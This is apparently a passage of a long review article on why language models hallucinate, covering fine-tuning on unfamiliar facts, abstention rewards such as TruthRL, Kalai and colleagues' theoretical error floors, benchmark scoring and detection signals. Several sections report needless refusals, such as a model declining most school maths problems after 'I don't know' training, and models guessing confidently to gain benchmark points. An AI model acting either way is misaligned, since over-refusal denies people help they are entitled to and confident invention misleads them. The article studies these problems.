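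Ghosal and colleagues explain this by a shortcut. Asked for the occupation of Edwin Wallock, an obscure actor, a model can use what it has stored about the name, or it can ignore the name and give a common occupation. If the stored link is weak, the shortcut pays off better in training, and the model learns to pay less attention to names. They proved that this happens in a model with a single attention layer, where the strength of a stored fact is

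S = φ(a)ᵀ W φ(s)

φ(s) and φ(a) are the vectors for the subject and the answer, and W is the matrix that holds the associations. S measures how strongly the subject's name alone points to the answer. The model gets the fact wrong once its attention to the name falls to d/S or lower, where d is a constant. A loss of attention can therefore make the model get facts with a low S wrong while it still gets those with a high S right, even though W hasn't changed.

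According to the same theory, training on well-known facts pushes attention back towards names. This fits the finding that a random half of the training questions worked almost as well as the best-known half. Llama 2 7B scored 61.4% on MMLU history questions after training on the best-known half, compared with 58.8% after training on the whole set.

A later experiment with invented people supports this account. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) first taught a small Qwen model some facts, so that they knew which ones were new to it. They then fine-tuned it on four kinds of fact, such as birth years and university subjects. When all the facts of one kind were new, the model lost more than half its accuracy on known facts of that kind and did worse on real questions from EntityQuestions.

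Even a few new facts severely reduced accuracy if the training set contained no familiar facts of the same kind. When Dang and colleagues kept familiar facts in the set, accuracy declined slowly at first. The model's attention to people's names fell along with its accuracy, and adding a small set of familiar facts late in training largely restored both. The overall share of new facts, which the 2024 experiment varied, therefore seems to matter less than how developers mix them with familiar ones.

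### Has the model learned to guess, or has it forgotten?

All these experiments measure how many known facts a model loses. The original suspicion concerned what a model does when it doesn't know. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this more directly. They proposed that a model has trouble learning separate answers to unfamiliar training questions, so it learns one "blind guess" that suits all of them as well as possible:

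P = argmin Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum covers the unfamiliar training examples, and sᵢ is the target for example i. The loss L measures how badly the guess P fits that target. The model should then fall back on P whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B several times, changing only the unfamiliar examples. In one multiple-choice run, the right answer to every unfamiliar training question was B or C. The less familiar the subject of a test question, the more often the model chose B or C. When all four letters were equally common in training, its answers drifted towards an even split as subjects became less familiar. On TriviaQA, a model trained on the true answers gave more false ones as questions became less familiar. When the researchers changed the targets for unfamiliar questions to "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that answer instead. Putting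 the same number of "I don't know" targets on random questions didn't work, because the model then declined familiar and unfamiliar questions equally often.

These results support the suspicion about guessing, but they don't explain why a model would forget Milan's country. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* argues that forgetting has a different cause. The study reproduced the 2024 result on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. The smallest model's accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown facts.

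The researchers then taught the model which country each of many invented places was in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. With a million invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the names were realistic and by no more than 4 when they were codes. With 10,000 places, the drop grew steadily from 2.1 points for pure codes, through two mixtures of codes and names, to 10.3 points for realistic names. Both kinds train a model to state facts it had no grounds for, so they should have done equal harm if the cause were a general habit of guessing.

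The study's explanation is interference between similar names. Suppose the model learns that a new place j is in country a. For an old place h, the score of a possible answer y then changes by roughly

η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

where η is the size of the training step. The first bracket measures how far the new answer favours y, using the model's output vectors u and their average ū under its current prediction. The second measures how much the internal vectors of the two places overlap. Bergadena's vector is close to Milan's, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece. A code has a much smaller overlap with Milan and does little harm.

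This is strong evidence against a habit of guessing that affects every question alike. It is weaker evidence against a habit tied to the kind of name, since a model might learn to guess only about names that look like those in its training examples, and no real city has a name like Loc_fcfb46ee. The wrong answers could help distinguish interference from guessing. If interference is the cause, the model should place Milan in the country of the invented places most similar to it, whereas if guessing is the cause, it should choose whichever country was common in training.

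Another result doesn't fit easily with the theory that models stop attending to names. When the researchers trained only the attention layers, the model kept 93.1% accuracy on old facts and learned about 1% of the new ones. Training only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, caused as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning. Changing the attention weights alone therefore did little damage, but training the feed-forward layers could still draw attention away from names, because those layers supply the input to later attention layers.

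Developers who want a model to learn new facts can reduce the forgetting by self-distillation. They save a copy of the model early in fine-tuning, then add a penalty when the model's output probabilities drift from the copy's. In one experiment, this cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost all the new ones. In a more realistic test with 15,000 examples of ordinary instructions, normal fine-tuning did fairly little damage, lowering accuracy on facts outside the training set from 82.0% to 79.5%, while self-distillation raised it to 85.2%.

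### Rewarding right answers

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, so it doesn't have to copy facts it lacks. Training, as in the VAKE method, makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. It can therefore make a right answer more likely only if the model already produces it sometimes.

Ma and Hewitt used this method to improve how GPT-OSS-20B reasons about facts. For each TriviaQA training question, the model reasoned and answered eight times. An exact answer earned 1 point, a longer answer that contained the right one earned 0.5 and anything else earned 0, with 0.1 off for breaking the required format. The reasoning itself earned nothing. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on reasoning by the original model that had led to right answers. They scored the results by having a second model extract the answer from each response:

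| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned on its own successful reasoning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

The gain on SimpleQA was not statistically significant. Exact matches on TriviaQA rose much more, from 36.5% to 63.6%, but most of that increase came from the model learning to give answers in the expected form.

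It is hard to tell whether the trained model recalls more or guesses better. Its reasoning grew only slightly, from an average of 94 tokens to 107, and Ma and Hewitt did not find the reasoning consistently better. Where the trained model succeeded and the original had failed, it often just named the right answer sooner. They say it sometimes seems to guess more accurately after a little thought, and they see better reasoning and better calibration as two ends of a spectrum.

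A quiz question offers no list of options, so guessing the right name more often still takes information from the weights. The trained model may have become better at choosing among candidate names, which for a user is an improvement in recall. But training penalized a false answer no more than "I don't know", so guessing could only help the model's score. Some of the gain could come from questions that it used to decline, and the published scores don't separate false answers from abstentions. Comparing pass@k before and after training would also help show whether training mostly made existing answers more likely. The tiny gain on SimpleQA is consistent with that explanation, because a model of this size probably holds few of those facts.

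### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Developers can also train a model to abstain. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), an early method, had a model answer every training question once and checked its answers. It then fine-tuned the model on the correct answers, each followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. At test time, the model is prompted again to say whether it is sure, and it can withhold its answer if it isn't. Accuracy rose considerably on the questions it answered.

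Accuracy on attempted questions can hide needless refusals, because a model can raise it by attempting only the easiest questions. In one variant, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers the model didn't know in the training data with "I don't know". Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the model attempted only 58.7% of them. As a share of all questions, right answers fell from 43.0% to about 36%, and false answers fell from 57% to about 22%. The relabelling also stopped accuracy on attempted questions from declining with longer training.

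*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) gives two reasons why this kind of fine-tuning causes needless refusals. The model may represent two questions in almost the same way, even though it is trained to answer one and to say "I don't know" to the other. Its abilities also change during training, so it may become able to answer a question that it is still being trained to decline.

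Reinforcement learning avoids the second problem by scoring the model's current answers. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer. When the model answers one question several times, an abstention beats the average reward only if false answers outnumber right ones. Training therefore encourages abstention on questions the model usually gets wrong and discourages it on those it usually gets right. If abstentions and false answers both earn −1, training doesn't favor abstentions over false answers.

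They trained Llama 3.1 8B on one set of questions and tested it on four. These are the averages without retrieval:

| Training | Right | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, −1 for abstaining | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
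| TruthRL, 0 for abstaining | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning did the most harm, perhaps partly because it trained the model to answer without reasoning first. TruthRL removed more than half of the false answers while lowering the share of right ones by only about one point. Its share of right answers was 5.7 points lower than that of the version that penalises abstention, though some of that difference presumably came from lucky guesses. Right answers fell further for Qwen2.5 7B, from 22.7% to 18.6%, while false ones fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

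The difference in needless refusals was greatest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that none of the training covered. Llama got 83.0% of them right before training. After fine-tuning with "I don't know" targets, it declined to answer 91.3% of them. After TruthRL, it declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

A developer can set the level of caution through the reward. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a false answer −λ, then answering with a probability p of being right earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is better than abstaining when

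p > λ / (1 + λ)

so the model should answer above 50% confidence if λ is 1 and above 90% if λ is 9. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained models with this reward after finding that leading models almost never abstained, even when the prompt warned of severe penalties for errors.

More caution soon means fewer right answers. In another test, with retrieved documents, Wei and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5. The share of declined questions rose from 24.0% to 33.7%, but false answers fell by only 3.6 percentage points, while right ones fell by 6.1. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also recommends a moderate reward and finds that larger models lose less accuracy.

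Trained caution may not carry over to ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues describe refusal as a general skill because it carried over to subjects outside the training data. But their test prompt always asked the model whether it was sure, as in training. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers removed this instruction from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero, so they advise developers to include it in every prompt.

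A model can also learn to explain why it is declining to answer. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewarded a model with 3 billion weights for naming the missing information when a question could not be answered as asked. The model became competitive with the far larger DeepSeek-R1 on such questions and still did well on answerable ones. But noticing a gap in a question is a different skill from noticing a gap in one's own knowledge, and a model may need separate training for each.

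## Why do models state falsehoods fluently, and how often do they do it now?

Developers can train models to say "I don't know", but models still invent facts and state them as fluently as real ones. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. A model can learn how dates are written from millions of examples, but not a birthday that its training text never mentions. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining therefore produces some false statements, and that the usual way of scoring models discourages developers from removing them.

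### Facts that appear only once

The argument goes back to Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It concerns base models, which have had pretraining but no further training. Kalai and Vempala assume ideal conditions, in which every training document is true and contains at most one fact. The facts are arbitrary, so nobody could work one out from the others. One example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. The argument has four steps:

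1. Count the facts that appear exactly once. Suppose that 20% of the statements of this kind in the training text give a fact that appears nowhere else in it.
2. By a rule that goes back to Alan Turing, this share is a good estimate of how often more text from the same source would state a fact missing from the training text. If one-off facts are common, the source probably has many more of them.
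3. A calibrated model makes statements about as often as they occur in real text. About 20% of its statements will therefore be ones that it never saw in training.
4. The model can't tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of that 20% will be false.

The errors in step 4 involve facts missing from the training text. A model could perfectly recall every fact that appeared there once and still make these errors, because those facts are used only to estimate how much is missing.

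Calibration usually means that a model's confidence matches how often its answers are right. Here it means that the statements a model generates with a given probability occur in real text with that probability on average. With n training documents, Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ share of once-seen facts − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

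For sandwiches, the third term is tiny because there are so many lunches that a person did not have. For birthdays, it is 300/364, or 82%, which makes the bound useless. Kalai and colleagues fixed this in 2025 with a version that also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers:

error rate ≥ share of once-seen facts − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

where N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, 20% of them once-seen birthdays, and perfect calibration, the floor is about 19%. With only a million examples it drops to about 8%, because the estimate is less certain. They also prove that some calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the share of once-seen facts, so for large training sets the floor is close to the best possible.

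Besides calibration, these results assume that the training examples are independent draws from a source that doesn't change, and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the rest. The results are weaker when facts follow patterns, since a model could guess the lunch of someone who eats the same thing every day. Errors in the training text would probably cause more hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework defines a fact as something that can occur in the source, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true.

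The bound explains errors about obscure birthdays better than errors about capital cities, which appear many times in the training text. Kalai and Vempala say it is also a weaker explanation for invented books and articles, since catalogues, CVs and other papers usually repeat the titles of real ones. They look for other causes of invented references, such as limited capacity. A model can also fail to recall a fact stored in its weights, and fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can make it worse at recalling familiar ones. All of these errors can add to the minimum rate set by the bound.

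### From judging statements to generating them

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues derived the floor from a more general result about telling true statements from false ones. They imagine a test in which half of the statements are true ones drawn from real text and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can take this test. If there are |E| possible falsehoods, it accepts a statement when its probability of generating that statement is above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. The result is

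generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of true statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration. It compares how much of the model's output consists of accepted statements with how much of real text does. The formula follows from the two kinds of mistake that the model can make in the test:

- It may accept a falsehood. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates an accepted one with a probability above 1/|E|. These mistakes therefore add at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.
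- It may reject a true statement. If the rejected true statements make up 10% of the test, they make up 20% of real text, since only half of the test comes from there. A calibrated model must then spend about 20% of its output on statements that it rejects. The true ones among them can take up at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of that output is false.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the model accepts a date only if its probability is above 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. The formula gives a generation error of at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. The true figure is 364/365, also 99.7%.

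The general result also covers errors not caused by missing facts. When asked ten separate times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered either two or three. The related reasoning model R1 spelled out the word and counted one. Because the question contained the necessary information, Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's mistake to the model being poorly suited to the task.

The formula still allows for a model that can recognise its own falsehoods, because the classifier in the proof uses only the probability of generating a statement. In the hidden-knowledge experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, this probability was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than asking the model to check them or probing its internal state. Methods for detecting invented facts can use these other signals.

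### Why a model that abstains can avoid the floor

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no false statements. It does not violate the bound because it is badly calibrated in the sense used here, since real text contains far more than admissions of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues also describe a slightly more useful model, which answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and declines everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work for a wider audience, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and Vempala had also rejected it in 2023, although the title of their paper suggests otherwise.

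The floor applies to a base model because pretraining rewards it for matching real text, but later training can move it away from this. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice test closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much weaker afterwards. The proofs use a different kind of calibration, so this result only illustrates the point.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) present the newest version of the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. They say that adding examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text is not enough to prevent hallucinations. A plausible reason is that these examples show when a writer lacked a fact, which doesn't indicate what facts the model lacks.

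A model that can abstain isn't necessarily useful, though. The proofs don't establish how many correct answers it must withhold to avoid giving wrong ones, which depends on how well it can tell the two apart.

### How scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". In 2025, Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its instructions an abstention could still score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

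On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets over three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower. A developer who chose between them by accuracy would pick o4-mini, even though it gives more wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining. As with the penalties used in reinforcement learning, a guess then raises the expected score only if its probability of being right is high enough, in this case above t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 by mistake.) A guess that is 60% likely to be right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point and the same guess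 averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the model should answer. Giving 0.75 points for abstaining and none for an error creates the same incentive as the 3-point penalty, because the guess averages 0.6 points, which is less than the model gets for abstaining.

Penalties for wrong answers have a long history in human exams. The newer part of Kalai and colleagues' proposal is to state the scoring rule in each question, in the benchmarks that developers already compete on. They call this an open rubric. It lets a model guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. With open rubrics, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

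They also tested a simple way of reducing hallucinations on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. All four models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so the method looks worse if judged by accuracy alone.

The mathematics shows that accuracy scores reward guessing, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from developers chasing those scores. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. TruthRL comes closest, since changing the reward for abstaining greatly changed how often a small model gave false answers. Telling models the scoring rule may not be enough either, since models rarely heeded such warnings in tests by Mohamadi and colleagues. A single confidence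 threshold also can't suit every use, because a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about how many people a lift can carry.

### How a familiar name can trigger an invented answer

To abstain at the right time, a model has to react differently to subjects it has facts about and subjects it doesn't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found part of the mechanism for this in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal state into many features, each active for a particular kind of input. Some features were active for the names of players, films, cities and songs that the model could recall facts about, and others for names that it couldn't.

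These features also influenced the answers. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the chat version of the model decline questions about familiar subjects, and strengthening a "known" feature made it invent details about unfamiliar ones. The researchers had found the features in the base model, which suggests that later training on when to decline builds on a distinction already produced by pretraining.

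Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline are active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known name" features, which suppress the default ones, so the model answers. The model declines to answer about Michael Batkin, an invented person, because his name doesn't activate the "known name" features. When the researchers switched those features on for Batkin, the model said he played chess.

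The refusal mechanism can fail without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. The researchers suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. If so, the mechanism responds to whether the model recognises a name, which is a poor guide to whether it has the fact it was asked for.

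An experiment in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) fits this account. They used the same question templates to ask newer models about both obscure and invented artworks and research papers. The models tended to abstain on the invented items and give false answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to guess about an obscure item because it leaves some trace in the training text. They did not look inside the models, so the result doesn't show that the same features were responsible.

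### One test, several hallucination rates

A "hallucination rate" can mean very different things depending on what the tester divides by. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions about business, law, health, software engineering and other subjects, without search. It defines the rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

The rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, so the formula leaves out right answers. The test also has a net score from −100 to 100, in which a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts 1.

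In early November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, with a net score of 46. It therefore got 68 − 46 = 22% of all the questions wrong. That left 10% that it declined or got partly right, so its hallucination rate was 22/32, or about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. These two figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. The table compares the two models by several measures, most of them calculated from the published figures:

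| Measure | Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, out of all questions | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 22% | 5% |
| Wrong answers, out of right and wrong answers | 24% | 7% |
| Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Net score, with 1 point off for a wrong answer | 46 | 54 |
| Score with 3 points off for a wrong answer | 2 | 45 |

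Claude is more accurate than Gemini but has a much higher hallucination rate. Claude scores better if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point; otherwise Gemini does. These comparisons assume the models' answers stay the same whatever the penalty, but either model might abstain more or less often if the prompt stated it.

The hallucination rate can also make a knowledgeable model look bad. Suppose two models each get 10% of the questions wrong, but one gets 80% right and the other only 20%. The first has a rate of 10/20, or 50%, and the second 10/80, or 12.5%, although the risk of a false answer to any given question is the same. A model that declined every question would score 0%. The lowest rate on the test was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, but that figure alone doesn't show how many questions it could answer.

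Models have improved considerably on this test. When it launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The best models now give far more right answers than wrong ones, even though the new version is harder because it leaves out questions that had become too easy. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were nearly the same, so there is little sign that developers have trained their models on the public ones.

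### What SimpleQA Verified rewards

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test that was difficult for the models of the time, with GPT-4o scoring below 50%. But some of the test's reference answers were wrong, and many questions were nearly the same, including 119 that asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, reduced the set to 1,000 questions. They removed repetitions, checked conflicting sources, and allowed a range for many numerical answers. They also favoured questions that three leading models had got wrong, so those models' error rates on this set overstate how often they would fail on the original.

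Its main score isn't a hallucination rate. It is F1, the harmonic mean of two shares: right answers out of all questions, and right answers out of attempted questions. This works out as

F1 = 2 × right answers / (all questions + attempted questions)

The score gives some credit for abstaining but still rewards fairly weak guesses. If a guess has probability p of being right, making it adds 1 to the score's denominator and, on average, 2p to its numerator, so guessing raises the score whenever p is more than half the current F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score in September 2025, 55.6%, and could have raised it with any guess more than about 28% likely to be right. That score is over a year old, so it is weak evidence of how today's best models perform.

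If we apply the same F1 formula to the AA-Omniscience figures, counting partly right answers as unattempted, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon tie at about 72%. F1 therefore doesn't reflect the large difference in how many wrong answers they give.

### Long answers with sources

Answers to short questions are much easier to grade than the long answers that people often want. HalluHard tests models in three-turn conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and requires them to cite sources for their factual claims. For the first three subjects, Fan and colleagues calculate the share of claims that are hallucinated, counting only claims that they could extract and check. For programming, they calculate the share of responses with at least one invented package, import or function call.

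| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, web search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

A claim counts as hallucinated if its cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support it, so a true claim with the wrong source also counts. The average also mixes a share of claims with a share of whole responses. For both reasons, a rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of what Claude wrote was false.

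Web search helped mostly by reducing invented sources. On research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. But the cited source still did not support 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Many papers were available only as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the search results. Search did not help GPT-5.2 on legal questions or Claude on programming.

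An automatic judge made these decisions. When Fan and colleagues compared its decisions with those of two people on about 120 claims from research answers, the judge agreed with them 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was right and 87.9% of the time on whether the reference supported the claim. The judge is accurate enough to show the large effect of search, but not to settle differences of a few points. The figures date from February 2026, and both models have since had successors.

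The same models can look almost perfect on another test. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 family models had a hallucination rate of about 1% on LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented topics, even without search. On HalluHard, GPT-5's rate was 64.8% with reasoning and 71.8% without. HalluHard covers more obscure subjects, requires the model to cite sources, and uses a judge to check whether those sources support each claim.

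### Errors in everyday use

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, choosing questions that members of the public might ask. Its staff assessed the answers to 22 of them for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, up-to-date information, consistency, and balance on civic questions. An answer could score poorly without being false, so the results don't give a hallucination rate.

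Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, or described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a separate analysis, Full Fact (2026) asked about fake content and false claims circulating online. Several models repeated misinformation, in some cases even after Full Fact had written about the claims. This analysis deliberately chose subjects on which false information was easy to find, so its results are compatible with the first set.

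Courts provide a more direct record of harm. Kalai and Vempala mention an early case in which a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited invented cases. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly false citations, which had passed 500 cases by late 2025. It includes only incidents that a court noticed and dealt with. It can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI, and a rising total may partly reflect wider use or closer checking.

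## Can a recalled fact be told from an invented one without looking it up?

An invented birthday looks just like a real one, but the model may have produced it differently. For example, it may have given the invented date a low probability, or it might give another date if asked again. Researchers have built many detectors that use such differences to look for false answers without consulting any outside source.

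Researchers usually measure a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The measure K from the hidden-knowledge experiments in *Inside-Out* is similar, but it compares answers to the same question rather than across questions. AUROC doesn't measure calibration. A model that reported 99% confidence in all its right answers and 98% in all its wrong ones would have an AUROC of 1, despite being overconfident about the wrong ones.

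### How probable the model finds its answer

The simplest signal is the probability the model assigned to its answer. But "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer and split the probability between them, so a low probability may only reflect the wording. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this by listing the possible answers with letters, so that the model only had to pick a letter. With this format, the probabilities from their largest models, with up to 52 billion weights, closely matched how often the answers were right. Replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

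For open questions, the model first answered, then received a second prompt that showed the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The probability the model gives to "True" is called P(True). This method worked better when the second prompt also showed several of the model's other answers to the same question. Adding worked examples mainly improved calibration rather than AUROC. The task is hard for models because they tend to rate their own answers as plausible.

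Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they know the answer, called P(IK) for "I know". A model trained on quiz questions could partly predict which mathematics and programming problems it would solve, but its estimates for those problems were poorly calibrated. When the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining text, each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, which suggests that the models were not only learning which questions are hard for everyone.

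Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared several signals on TriviaQA, including a classifier that reads the model's internal state. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" decides whether the answer is right, so they also tried using just the tokens of the answer itself. These are the AUROCs:

| Signal | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
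|---|---|---|
| Average token score, whole response | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Lowest token score, whole response | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Lowest token score, answer only | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Classifier, last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Classifier, last token of the answer | 0.85 | 0.83 |

(The token scores are the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities.)

The choice of tokens mattered about as much as the choice of signal. For Llama, the lowest token score in the answer did nearly as well as the best classifier and needed no training.

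Both the answer's probability and P(True) fail when a model is confidently wrong, as Gemma was when it named BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58 bus.

### Confidence stated in words

Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, but anyone can ask a model how sure it is. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model a question with its full answer and asks for a number from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"). The idea dates from 2022, when Lin and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence on arithmetic problems. According to *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the confidence stated by models trained on human feedback was sometimes better calibrated than the models' probabilities.

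When a model's stated confidence fails to separate right answers from wrong ones, it is usually because it hardly changes. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion weights stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. On questions where stated confidence was barely better than chance, classifiers trained on the models' internal states reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8. The internal states therefore contained some information about the models' errors that didn't affect their stated confidence.

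A developer can correct consistent overconfidence by measuring how often answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right, then replacing 95% with the measured accuracy. But if a model's stated confidence is always 95%, every answer will still get the same number after the correction, so the number can't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

Some reasoning models do better. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) made this kind of correction for three models and compared several ways of estimating confidence. Stated confidence gave the best estimates for GPT-OSS-20B, while classifiers on internal states were generally best for the other two. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) also found weaknesses in the confidence that commercial frontier models state.

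### Agreement among repeated answers

An invented fact will probably change if the model is asked again. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul and colleagues, 2023) uses this to check longer texts. As *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the method samples several responses to the same prompt and flags the sentences that the other responses contradict. It needs no access to the model's probabilities or internal states.

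Counting identical answers would exaggerate the disagreement, since a model can word one answer in many ways. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, groups answers by meaning first:

1. The model answers the same question N times, with random sampling.
2. A second model judges which answers mean the same thing, usually by checking whether each implies the other.
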